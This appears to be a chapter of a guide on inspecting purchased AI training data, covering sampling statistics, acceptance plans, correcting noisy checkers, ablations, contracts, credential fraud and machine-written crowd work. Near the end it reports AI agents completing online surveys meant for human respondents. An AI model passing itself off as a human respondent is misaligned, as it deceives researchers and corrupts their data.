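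A misspelling matters less than a wrong answer, so the buyer should also classify faults by severity. A reference answer in which the landlord must pay the whole $26,000 has a critical fault, since it would teach the model something false. A rubric that omits written notice has a major fault. A wrong house number that doesn't affect any score is a minor fault. The buyer can then set a separate limit for each severity level, such as no critical, four major and ten minor faults in a sample of 100.

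It helps to give checkers a list of fault types, so that the vendor can see what to repair in the items nobody sampled. Meena and colleagues describe how reviewers at Centific marked each fault as a missing label, a wrong label, or a label that started or ended in the wrong place. Items that allow several reasonable answers need a looser standard. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) suggests asking only whether the label makes sense at all.

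### Drawing the sample

虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a Chinese report on the data trade, describes an order for 100,000 questions and answers in law, medicine and programming. Because large buyers can usually check only 3 to 5% of a delivery, the subcontractors polished the first 5% of the items and generated the rest with scripts.

Checking 3% of that order would have been plenty if the items had been chosen randomly, since 3,000 random items give a very precise estimate. The precision of a random sample depends mainly on the number of items in it and hardly at all on the percentage of the batch. The buyer's mistake was to let the subcontractors predict which items it would read. A buyer should therefore wait for the whole batch, let a computer pick the items at random, and keep the selection secret until it has decided whether to accept the batch.

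The buyer can improve on a plain random sample by stratifying it, which means drawing separately from each creator's work and each topic. If 20 lawyers wrote the items, the buyer could draw five from each. If the buyer checks a larger share of the items on a small topic, it has to weight the results by each topic's share of the batch. For example, a batch might have 1,800 items on ordinary repairs and 200 on bankrupt tenants. The checker reads 50 of each and finds one faulty repair item (2%) and ten faulty bankruptcy items (20%). The plain average is 11%, but the estimated fault rate for the batch is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%, or 3.8%.

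The checkers should work for the buyer and not see the vendor's verdicts. They should also read items that the vendor accepted automatically, because two annotators who share a misunderstanding could agree on wrong answers every time and have them accepted. Centific's system accepted a task when two annotators agreed closely enough. The threshold varied by language and country but was at least 85%. Reviewers read only 10 to 15% of the production data.

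### What a sample can show

A batch can contain faulty items even when a sample from it contains none. If 3% of the items in a batch are faulty, a sample of 100 will contain no faulty items about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A buyer who finds no faults in 100 items can therefore be 95% confident only that the fault rate is below about 3%. For a sample of n items with no faults, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n.

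Estimating a rate takes more items. For a margin of error e at 95% confidence, the sample size is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

where p is the expected fault rate. Measuring a rate of 10% to within 3 percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384 items. In a batch of only 2,000, about 322 are enough, because the sample covers a good part of the batch. Halving the margin takes roughly four times as many items, unless the batch runs out first.

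Klie and colleagues read 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Only 18% of the papers with human annotation reported an error rate. Those papers checked a median of 200 items, and none justified its sample size statistically. Klie and colleagues recommend checking at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller.

TACRED, a dataset of relations between people and organisations, shows how an inspection can underestimate errors. Its creators inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Other researchers later checked the whole dataset and put the figure at 23.9%. Twenty errors in 300 randomly drawn items give a range of about 4% to 10%, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference. The first checkers must have missed many errors or used a more lenient definition. Checking 3,000 items the same way would have narrowed the range but left the estimate too low.

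### Choosing a rule for acceptance

A buyer who only has to accept or reject a batch doesn't need a precise estimate. It can check n items and accept the batch if no more than c are faulty. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the US standards agency's handbook of statistics, gives the chance that a batch with fault rate p will pass:

P(accept) = Σ [n! / (d!(n − d)!)] p^d (1 − p)^(n − d), summed over d from 0 to c

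Each term is the chance of finding exactly d faulty items. The following table compares four rules. The first rule is NIST's example.

| Items checked | Most faulty items allowed | Passes at 2% faulty | Passes at 5% | Passes at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 3 | 98% | 74% | 39% |
| 100 | 2 | 68% | 12% | 1% |
| 100 | 4 | 95% | 44% | 9% |
| 200 | 8 | 98% | 33% | 2% |

If a buyer enforces a 2% limit by checking 100 items and allowing two faulty ones, they will reject nearly a third of the batches whose fault rate is exactly 2%. Statisticians call the chance of rejecting a good batch the producer's risk, and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. Allowing four faulty items greatly reduces the producer's risk, and the buyer still rejects about nine in ten of the batches with an 8% fault rate. To reduce both risks, the buyer has to check more items.

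Rejecting batches doesn't by itself improve quality when all batches have the same fault rate. If every batch from a vendor has a 5% fault rate, the third rule accepts 44% of them, and these are no better than the ones it rejects. Any improvement depends on what the vendor does with the rejected batches. NIST calculates the effect of checking rejected batches in full and replacing every faulty item. Under its example rule, the average fault rate after inspection peaks at 3.7%, when the delivered batches have a 6% fault rate. Worse batches lead to a better final result because the buyer rejects nearly all of them, and their faulty items are then replaced. This calculation assumes that the full check finds every fault, but every lawyer misses some.

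### Correcting for checkers who make mistakes

If a checker catches 80% of the faulty items and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, a batch with a true fault rate of 10% will appear to have a rate of 0.8 × 10% + 0.05 × 90%, or 12.5%. The buyer can recover the true rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests, and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for language models that grade answers:

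true rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the share of faulty items that the checker flags, and f is the share of sound items that it flags by mistake. In the example, (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.10.

The correction matters most for good batches, which would otherwise often be rejected unfairly. At a true error rate of 2%, this checker will flag 6.5% of the items, and the batch will pass the rule of four in 100 only about 21% of the time, instead of the 95% expected if the checker made no mistakes.

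The buyer can measure s and f with gold items, some faulty and some sound. When faults are rare, measuring f accurately matters more, because f applies to the sound items, which are nearly all of them. If the buyer believes f is 5% when it is really 7%, the corrected estimate will be 10% when the true fault rate is 7.5%. Believing s is 80% when it is really 70% causes a smaller error, an estimate of 10% when the true rate is 11.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to choose the mix of faulty and sound gold items so that the final estimate is more precise.

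A simpler remedy is to have a second lawyer confirm each flag. A sample of 384 items would produce about 48 flags, and rereading them would cost $3,600. If the second lawyer removes all the false alarms, f is zero and the buyer only has to divide the observed rate by s.

A weak checker's results cannot be reliably corrected. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the checker flags faulty items only slightly more often than sound ones. If it flags 30% of the faulty items and 20% of the sound ones, one extra flag in a sample of 100 raises the estimated fault rate by ten points. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines language models that check the conversations of AI agents handling transactions. In one batch, the checking model reported no failures, although it recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. The paper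 concludes that, without independent human data, a report of no failures puts no limit on the true failure rate. Even if a buyer knew that its checker reliably caught one fault in five, the fault rate could still be about 15% after a clean sample of 100.

### When a few people make most of the faults

Faults are seldom spread evenly across a team. If two of the 20 lawyers misunderstood the cost limit and 60% of their items are faulty, while the other 18 have a fault rate of 2%, the batch contains 156 faulty items, or 7.8%. A random sample from the whole batch will estimate that figure correctly. But if the buyer takes 100 items from only five of the lawyers, perhaps because their work arrived first, the sample has a 55% chance of missing both of the lawyers with high fault rates. The batch will then appear to have a fault rate of about 2%.

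Sampling by person also helps the buyer decide whose work to check further. After checking five items from each lawyer, the buyer could check all the work of anyone with two or more faulty items. This would catch each of the two weak lawyers 91% of the time, with only a 7% chance of singling out at least one of the other 18. Checking the two weak lawyers' remaining 190 items costs $14,250, compared with $142,500 for all 1,900 unchecked items. After the two correct their work, about 1.8% of the batch would still be faulty.

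Checking five items from each of 200 creators would be too expensive. The buyer can instead check one item from each, then several more from anyone whose first item was faulty. To allow this, the delivery file needs to label each item with a code for its creator, though it doesn't need names.

Clustering also affects the margin of error when the buyer samples only some of the creators or wants to predict the quality of the next batch. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* describes a method that also applies here.

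In this 2026 study, GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on a scientific paper made a similar point. To see how much the corrected rate varied, the researchers recalculated it 10,000 times, each time on a random draw of papers with repeats allowed. They drew whole papers rather than individual pairs because pairs from the same paper resemble one another. A buyer can do the same by drawing creators instead of papers. The researchers also acknowledge that the correction assumes the checker's error rates are constant, but a lawyer who catches 80% of the faults in shop leases may catch a smaller share in laboratory leases.

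### Does the data improve a model?

A batch of training data can pass inspection and still be of little use, because even 2,000 flawless rubrics teach a model little if it already handles such leases well. The buyer therefore needs to run an ablation as well as an inspection.

The buyer trains copies of a small model, or of an early version of the real one, with and without the new batch under identical settings. A third copy should get an equal amount of older lease data instead, because otherwise the buyer can't tell whether an improvement came from the quality of the new items or just from extra training. The buyer then tests all the copies on the same unseen lease tasks and on general tests that would reveal damage to other skills. The buyer repeats the runs with different random seeds, since results vary between runs even on the same data.

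Small gains are hard to detect. If one model scores 60% on 200 test tasks and another scores 64%, the margin of error on the difference is nearly 10 points when their results are independent. With 1,200 tasks it is about 4 points. Comparing the models task by task narrows the margin, because both tend to fail the same hard tasks.

Test results also depend on the buyer. According to 虎嗅网, model developers often judge data by eye or with a run on a very small model, and the same batch frequently does well at one developer and badly at another. The developer with the poor result may already have had similar data, or its small model may have been too weak to learn from the items. A disappointing run is therefore poor evidence that the vendor did bad work.

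A good result can also mislead. In an interview in 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*, Yunzhong He, who leads research on post-training and evaluation at Scale AI, warned that data made to resemble a benchmark raises the score without necessarily making the model more useful, though he added that data for a particular skill will always have something in common with a test of it. The buyer's best protection is to test the model on tasks that the vendor has never seen and that differ in form from the purchased items.

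Buyers evidently act on these tests despite their weaknesses. Huxiu reports that in China, developers test vendors one by one and any blacklisting is permanent. It links the blacklisting to developers calculating the return on their spending.

The buyer should test the software of a task environment before training a model on it. In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W draws on experience of reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models and describes environments so faulty that researchers had to throw them away. In one, a simulated customer database returns old data under load, so a model that makes a sensible decision loses points and learns to avoid the correct procedure. Auriel W's rule of thumb is that if more than 5% of attempts fail because of the environment, the developer should fix the environment first.

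The buyer can look for such failures by replaying a correct solution many times, with other copies running in parallel, and confirming that it always gets full marks. Ten replays are too few, because an environment that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of passing all ten. Sixty replays reduce that chance to about 5%. The buyer also has to read some of the recorded attempts, because some environments return a default value instead of an error message when a request takes too long.

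The tasks must also be neither trivial nor impossible, because the model learns nothing from a task if every attempt gets the same score. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at environment companies and AI developers for the research group Epoch AI. Several wanted the model to succeed in at least 2 or 3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. But a model that solves a task 2% of the time has a 27% chance of failing 64 times in a row, so a buyer should have a person attempt the task blind before rejecting it as impossible.

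Barber and Denain say a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and cite an estimate by Mechanize that developers spend about $2,400 on computing per task during training. If 8% of 1,000 tasks at $1,000 each are broken, the developer loses $80,000 on the tasks and about $190,000 on computing. By these figures, a developer that skips acceptance tests is likely to lose more money than it saves.

### What to write into the contract

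How the buyer deducts for faults determines whether the vendor profits from checking its own work. On the lease order, the vendor could save $150,000 by skipping its internal review, which would raise the fault rate from 6% to 20%. If the buyer withholds payment only for the faulty items in its sample of 100, the vendor loses about 20 × $560, or $11,200, and keeps most of the savings. If the buyer applies the sample's fault rate to the whole batch, the vendor loses payment for 280 more items, or about $157,000, so doing the review is slightly more profitable than skipping it. If the buyer returns the batch and pays nothing until it passes, the vendor has to do the review anyway and saves nothing.

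The acceptance threshold has to match the work the buyer is paying for. In this example, one review leaves a fault rate of 6%, and a batch at that rate has only a 28% chance of passing the rule that allows at most four faults in a sample of 100. A second, independent review lowers the rate to 1.8% and raises the chance of passing to about 96%. A buyer who demands a 2% fault rate but pays for only one review can expect the vendor to dispute every flag and raise its price for the next order.

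Large batches make these disputes worse, because over a million dollars can depend on one faulty item. Splitting the order into four batches of 500 puts less money at risk in each decision and reveals misunderstandings earlier. But a smaller batch needs nearly as large a sample, so inspection costs rise from $7,500 to almost $30,000. Klie and colleagues suggest larger batches and lighter checks once the process is stable, which also rewards a reliable vendor with faster payment.

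The terms for rework should require a fresh random sample after each return. Otherwise, the vendor can fix only the items the buyer complained about. The terms should also limit resubmissions. A batch with a 5% fault rate has a 44% chance of passing the rule of four in 100, so a vendor who submits it three times without changing anything has an 82% chance of getting it through. Asking for a list of changes makes it harder to resubmit an unchanged batch.

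The vendor may try to pass its losses on to the workers. If it refuses to pay a lawyer for a rejected item, the lawyer loses $300 for three hours' work, possibly because a checker made a mistake. The lawyer will then sensibly avoid difficult leases. Klie and colleagues advise paying for completed work unless there is compelling evidence of excessive fraud. The contract can require the vendor to do this and to bear the cost of rejection, since the vendor chose the workers and the reviewers.

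Audit rights let the buyer see what it is paying for. In the order that 虎嗅网 describes, the buyer paid 50 yuan per item. The main contractor passed the work on at 30 yuan, a second company passed it on at 12 to 15, and the students who did it received between 1.5 and 3 yuan, at most 6% of the price. Raising the acceptance threshold will not get expert medical answers at that rate. The buyer should have the right to approve subcontractors, see what workers earn per item, and inspect drafts and review decisions. A vendor that expects an inspection has less to gain from subcontracting cheaply.

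The buyer can order 200 items first, pay for those that pass inspection, and use the ablation result to decide whether to order the other 1,800. This is better than making part of the payment depend on the ablation, because the vendor can't control the buyer's model or training methods and, if paid by the result, would have a reason to imitate the buyer's test. If 200 items are too few to produce a measurable gain, the buyer can pool several small orders from the same vendor before running the ablation.

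## Careless, dishonest and machine-written work

Some faults that inspectors find are honest mistakes. Others come from people who guessed, pasted in a chatbot's answer or lied about who they were. The buyer has to tell these apart, because a training session will help a lawyer who misread a clause in a lease but not one who never opened the lease.

### Guessing, and approving without reading

Annotators are most tempted to guess in preference comparisons, because a guess can't be recognized from the label. If one annotator in ten clicks at random, the random clicking will make about 5% of all labels wrong, since half of those clicks will happen to be right. An annotator who deliberately picks the worse reply produces twice as many wrong labels as one who clicks at random.

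The usual signs of careless work are answers that arrive faster than anyone could read the replies, and long runs of the same choice. A cheap test is to show the annotator ten earlier pairs again with the two replies swapped. An annotator who clicks at random has about a 5.5% chance of picking the same reply as before in at least eight of the ten pairs, while one who is 90% consistent has a 93% chance. At ten minutes per pair and $100 an hour, the test costs about $170 per annotator. Unlike a gold item, it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. But it misses an annotator who always picks the longer reply, because they will pick the same reply both times.

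Reviewers can also approve work without reading it. A reviewer who is paid per item, or judged on how fast the queue empties, gains nothing by finding a fault. Approvals within seconds are a good reason for suspicion, and planted faults can quickly show whether a reviewer is reading the work. A reviewer who reads everything and catches 70% of faults will miss all five of five planted faults only about once in 400 tests. Five reviews cost $375, and a lawyer also has to spend time writing convincing faults.

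### False credentials, rented accounts and the wrong expert

Lawyers earn more than generalists, which gives people a reason to claim a law degree they don't have. They can get the legal vocabulary from a chatbot, so their first few items may look fine. Looking up a licence in a public register takes perhaps 15 minutes, so checking 20 lawyers costs $500 at the same hourly rate. The vendor should do this before anyone starts work.

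A genuine licence is little use if someone else does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in accounts on Outlier, Scale AI's platform, and on similar sites. Outlier's pay depends on the worker's country, so people in poorer countries rent European or American accounts and split the earnings with the holder. When AlgorithmWatch's reporters advertised for someone to work on an account for 40% of its earnings, they spoke to six people in Kenya. One said that the holder of a Canadian account already paid 50%. If an account earns $35 an hour, a worker on a 40% share gets $14 and the account holder keeps $21.

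Outlier checks a phone number, an identity document and tax details at sign-up, but the real account holder can supply all of these. The worker then connects through a residential proxy, so the traffic appears to come from an ordinary home in the right country. It's hard to tell how large the trade is. One seller claimed to prepare ten accounts a day, but sellers also cheat their customers. The reporters paid $100 for an account they never received. Another man complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, so its checks evidently catch some. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity and monitors behaviour for signs of fraud.

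Several accounts on one internet connection are a warning sign that accounts are being rented, although families and colleagues share connections too. Better evidence comes from an unannounced video call in which the lawyer shows their face and spends ten minutes explaining a recent item. The call also exposes people who don't understand what they submitted. Calling 20 lawyers costs about $670, counting the caller's time. Paying the same rate in every country would remove the main reason to rent an account, but it would also raise the vendor's wage bill.

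Honest, qualified people also take on work they can't do well, often because they may lose the next job if they decline. This shows up as a cluster of faults in one topic. In the earlier example, 20% of the items on bankrupt tenants were faulty, compared with 2% of those on ordinary repairs. If insolvency lawyers cost an extra $50 an hour and brought the rate down to 2%, assigning all 200 bankruptcy items to them would cost $30,000 more and prevent 36 faults, or about $830 per fault. A button that lets a lawyer decline a task without penalty is cheaper, provided the vendor has someone else to give the task to.

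### Scale AI's work for Google

Several of these problems occurred in a project that Scale AI ran for Google's chatbot between March 2023 and April 2024. Sam Blum reported the case in *Inc.* magazine in June 2025, using internal documents and interviews with former contractors. Landymore summarises Blum's findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*.

The programme, called "Bulba Experts", was supposed to use specialists in the relevant fields. According to the documents, contributors instead flooded it with spam, defined as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". This definition is too broad to be useful, because it covers both gibberish, which is evidence of bad faith, and incorrect information, which a person may write by mistake or because they received the wrong task.

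Former contractors described how spammers got in. One who had managed a queue on Remotasks, another Scale AI platform, said that nobody verified the degrees clients required or ran background checks. The team that assigned contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" on this manager's group, and there weren't enough people to track them down. Many spammers were paid anyway, and some who were caught came back using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

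Reviewing every item could not have solved a problem of that size. If 800 people each submit five tasks a day and a reviewer spends five minutes on each task, the project needs 42 reviewers for those submissions alone. Checking each newcomer's first two tasks before assigning more would take about 133 hours in total, and most of the 800 would get no further tasks.

Scale AI tried other remedies. In memos and guidelines, it told staff to reject or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. This shut out honest workers there, while anyone with a VPN could get around the ban. The ban probably made rented accounts from other countries more valuable. Scale AI also advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect text written by ChatGPT.

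A Scale AI spokesperson said the story contained many inaccuracies. According to the company, the documents show that it had safeguards to detect spam and remove it before delivery. Much of what Blum reported is compatible with this claim, since a vendor that defines spam and tells staff to look for it has some safeguards. The published material doesn't establish how much spam reached Google. To find out, Google would have needed its own experts to check a random sample of what it received.

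### How often workers use a language model

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West made the first well-known estimate of how much crowd work was machine-written in June 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts, and trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries apart from human ones written for an earlier study. It classified 21 of the 46 new summaries as machine-written, or 15 when the researchers required 98% confidence, so they estimated the share at 33% to 46%. They also recorded keystrokes, and the classifier labelled all five summaries that workers typed without pasting as human.

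A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the task on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, they estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used a language model. Both figures are probably higher than for crowd work in general, because summarising is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, and nobody had told these workers not to use one.

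Later studies used different methods and found lower rates on Prolific. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026) analysed the keystrokes of 928 participants from mid-2025. It flagged people who pasted text or typed far too few characters for the length of their answer, then compared their keystrokes with the answer by hand. About 9% had submitted text that their keystrokes could not have produced, despite measures to deter them. Some may have copied from another person or a document instead of a chatbot.

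For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in summer 2025. They flagged anyone who copied a question and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. This was 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. With about 50 people on each platform, neither figure is precise, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together or running several accounts.

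The most direct evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), for which Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues got 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to share their chat histories and work records. The records covered 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. The researchers used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had contributed to the answer in each exchange that took place during a task. Its labels agreed fairly well with a researcher's on 100 tasks (kappa = 0.76).

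Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT on at least one submission, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions. This explains much of the disagreement between studies, because the share of workers who use AI can be very high even when the share of items it contributes to is low. The rate showed no upward trend over the three years. The 1% figure could be too low, since three quarters of the workers also used other AI services, whose histories the researchers didn't collect. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the group was a regular ChatGPT user.

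Twenty-one workers, or 5% of the group, produced 64% of the assisted submissions. Without them, the rate would have been 0.4%. A vendor whose workers show the same pattern could remove most of its machine-written data by investigating a few people thoroughly.

The 1% figure may not apply to an order of lease rubrics. Sehgal and colleagues found that workers used ChatGPT more on longer and better-paid tasks, and a lease item takes three hours and pays $300. None of these studies included contractors at Mercor, Scale AI or a similar vendor. According to The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026), Mercor says it has caught some of its contractors using AI to critique AI, but it gives no rate.

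Estimates of fully automated respondents, where an AI agent completes a whole survey unaided, differ even more. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study by Prolific staff and academics that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. In a trial, Prolific's checking tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people, though a sample that small can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to 2.4%. Prolific also funded the study, and outside researchers can't test the tool.

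*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that 6% to 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. People can also fail such tests through carelessness. Even the responses that Prolific's tool flagged were poor, whereas modern chatbots did far better on the same survey, so the researchers suspect that the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts.

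### What a detector can prove

General-purpose text detectors did badly from the start. In 2023, OpenAI's detector recognised only 26% of machine-written text. GPTZero, a commercial detector, detected six of the ten ChatGPT summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues gave it. Their custom classifier was right at least 97% of the time, but they tested it on summaries produced with the same model and instructions as its training data. A worker who uses another chatbot, or asks for a plainer style, may well go undetected.

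People also have trouble spotting machine-written work. Two raters in Xu and Malkin's study judged whether each participant had used a model. A fifth of the people they suspected had neither shown suspicious copying nor admitted using AI, and the raters missed 11 others who had done one or the other. Speed isn't a reliable sign either. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers who collect written answers online. Of the 44 who had noticed machine-written text, 64% named unusually fast work as a sign. But the suspected users in Xu and Malkin's study were slower than everyone else, with a median time of about ten minutes compared with six, although the difference could have been chance.

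Records of how someone wrote an answer are stronger evidence of chatbot use than the answer itself. One participant pasted text containing the words "Ask ChatGPT", which are part of the chatbot's screen, and deleted them before submitting. Most cases are less clear. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* warns that simple checks on typing speed, or on whether someone leaves the page, wrongly flag fast typists and people working from notes. Pasting can also be legitimate, since many lawyers draft in a word processor and paste in the result.

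Even a detector that rarely flags honest work will flag many honest people if each submits many items. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest work, a lawyer who writes 100 items without a chatbot has a 63% chance of at least one flag. A vendor with 20 honest lawyers would lose about 13 of them if it dismissed people after one flag. Counting each person's flags works much better. If the detector catches 80% of machine-written items, someone who uses a chatbot for 30 of their 100 items will get about 25 flags, while an honest lawyer will average one. But the detector may repeatedly flag a lawyer whose style is smooth and formal, so the vendor should talk to anyone with a high count before penalizing them.

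Many people who collect data go straight to penalizing workers. Of the 44 researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues, 39% had rejected submissions, 39% had blocked workers and 16% had withheld payment. They relied mostly on stylistic signs. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale AI's records marked some workers as cheating and others as "mistakenly banned".

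An honest lawyer whose item is rejected this way loses $300 and perhaps all future work on the platform. Those who remain learn to write worse, adding typos or clumsy sentences to avoid being flagged by the detector. In a fair procedure, unlike in the OpenAI projects described earlier, the vendor tells the lawyer what aroused suspicion, looks at the drafts and asks for an explanation of the answer. A 15-minute call costs $50 in total for the two people on it. The vendor should pay for the item unless the evidence is strong, and someone other than the accuser should decide.

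A buyer can measure a detector's false alarms before using it by running it on similar text from before late 2022, when almost nobody had a chatbot. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) compared seven surveys from before and after that date and found a marked rise in flagged answers. Its method also flagged low-quality and irrelevant answers, which may be worth reviewing anyway but don't prove that anyone used AI.

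### Discouraging it

Asking workers not to use a chatbot costs almost nothing. In a second experiment with 720 workers, Veselovsky and colleagues combined a direct request with showing the text as an image, so that nobody could copy it. Estimated use fell from 28% to 16%. A vague request for a summary "in your own words" had almost no effect. With the direct request, however, even the summaries that appeared to be human-written contained fewer of the abstract's essential terms.

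Asking for answers from real people also stops some AI agents from completing surveys. When Xu and Malkin tested three agents in February 2026, Google's Gemini refused to fill in the survey at all. Anthropic's Claude often completed the ordinary version but refused all 30 times when the survey included this request. Perplexity's agent still completed seven of 30 surveys with the request.

Blocking copy and paste is riskier. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Another 14% left no keystroke record, which suggests they had tampered with the page. The block also removes the best evidence of machine use, because it stops participants from pasting text.

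Self-reports are worth collecting, but people often hide what they did. Of the 31 workers whom Veselovsky and colleagues had caught by the most reliable signs, only 11 later admitted it.

Penalties are evidently rare on Prolific. Sehgal and colleagues identified 60 submissions in which workers had used ChatGPT despite instructions not to, and the researchers who commissioned them paid for every one. A high approval rating is therefore weak evidence that a worker follows the rules. About half of all AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, which Prolific's text detector doesn't examine. Buyers of preference labels have the same problem, because a click contains no text to analyse.

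### What the buyer loses

Machine-written work often passes an ordinary quality check, and an inspector who looks only for wrong answers may prefer it to a human expert's. In the summarising task, the suspected machine summaries kept 40% of the essential terms and the human ones 31%. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* argues that researchers can therefore no longer treat a careful, coherent answer as a sign of good data.

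But the buyer paid about $560 for an item to get information its model lacked. It could have generated a chatbot's answer itself for very little, and known which model wrote it. Machine-written answers are also more alike. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same meaning, suspected machine answers to one of Xu and Malkin's questions averaged 0.54, compared with 0.35 for the others. If 20 lawyers consult the same chatbot, the buyer may get the same point of view from all of them. Vendors also worry about model collapse, in which models gradually degrade as they train on other models' output.

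The damage is easiest to measure in test data. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* tested GPT-4 on assigning themes to quotations, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and wrongly added themes. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels that people had chosen unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The model was the same in both cases, but the second set of labels was closer to its suggestions. Annotators who secretly consult a chatbot while labelling a test could inflate that chatbot's score in the same way.

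Some uses of a model are defensible. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of Prolific participants in which about a third had used AI for open-ended questions, most commonly because they needed help expressing their thoughts. Such help would spoil a study of how people write, but a lease rubric is valuable for the lawyer's judgment. A sensible rule for the lease order is that, before opening a chatbot, the lawyer decides who pays, how much, and which points the rubric rewards. The chatbot may then correct the English or check the arithmetic. The lawyer rereads the result, because even light editing can change the meaning, and the provenance record keeps both versions.

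The buyer should allow no help from a model with preference labels, because it is buying the person's own choice. The same applies to independent answers to test questions. Where the buyer permits a model, it should provide one inside the work form and save the worker's exchanges with it. A total ban is simpler to write, but it treats a lawyer who uses a model to fix a comma the same as one who has it do the whole task.

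### Do bad conditions cause bad data?

Workers often attribute poor work to too little time and training. AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. More than half of those who had a time estimate for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. About 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Workers also complained about unclear evaluation metrics and unpaid training.

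Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. A quarter of the workers spent more than eight hours a week waiting at the computer for tasks, and only 30% of all respondents were paid for this waiting time. For someone on median pay, eight unpaid hours a week reduce real pay to less than $12 an hour.

Higher pay doesn't necessarily bring stability. *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling* (Bitter, 2026) draws on interviews with four people who trained AI through Uber, three of them on Google projects. They earned more per hour than in similar jobs, but described sudden changes and a lack of training. Uber dismissed one experienced contractor after about a week without giving a reason. Another, recruited at $150 an hour, never received any work. Uber and Google did not respond to requests for comment.

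*The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) draws on Dzieza's interviews with more than 30 workers. One, a retail expert, wrote prompts that a model would fail, and Mercor cut the time allowed for each from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. The expert responded by switching off the tracking software, asking two chatbots how to make a prompt they couldn't answer, and then asking another to make the result sound human.

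That is a believable cause of bad data, but the evidence is mixed. Xu and Malkin paid $15 an hour on both platforms and still found ten times as many suspected AI users on Mechanical Turk, so pay can't explain that gap. Doubling the length of the survey didn't increase suspected use. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use on better-paid tasks, perhaps because those tasks involve more writing. But a researcher quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* blamed careless answers in one survey partly on low pay for a long and boring task.

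The union asked workers whether they had enough time but didn't check their work for errors, so its survey can't settle the matter. The survey still deserves weight because workers are well placed to notice when they are skipping steps. Short deadlines combined with the threat of removal seem a better explanation than low pay alone.

A buyer could test the effect of deadlines directly. Each of the 20 lawyers would write five items with a three-hour limit and five with a two-hour limit, in random order, and an independent lawyer would check all 200 without knowing the time limit for each. The checking would cost $15,000. The test would probably detect a rise in faulty drafts from 20% to 40%, but not a rise from 20% to 25%.

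At a fixed price per item, a vendor that cuts the time spent on each item from three hours to two saves $200,000 on 2,000 items. If this raises the share of faulty drafts from 20% to 30%, and reviewers catch 70% of the faulty ones, the buyer receives 60 more faulty items. The buyer can prevent this with a contract that sets a minimum paid time per item and requires pay for training and waiting.

### Watching the screen

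Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software. Dzieza describes one such program, Insightful, which records working time to the second and monitors everything on the computer. Workers may lose pay for time it classes as unproductive, and after a few minutes without typing it displays a prompt to check whether the person is still working. Vendors say they need such software to bill hours accurately and to stop people from using AI.

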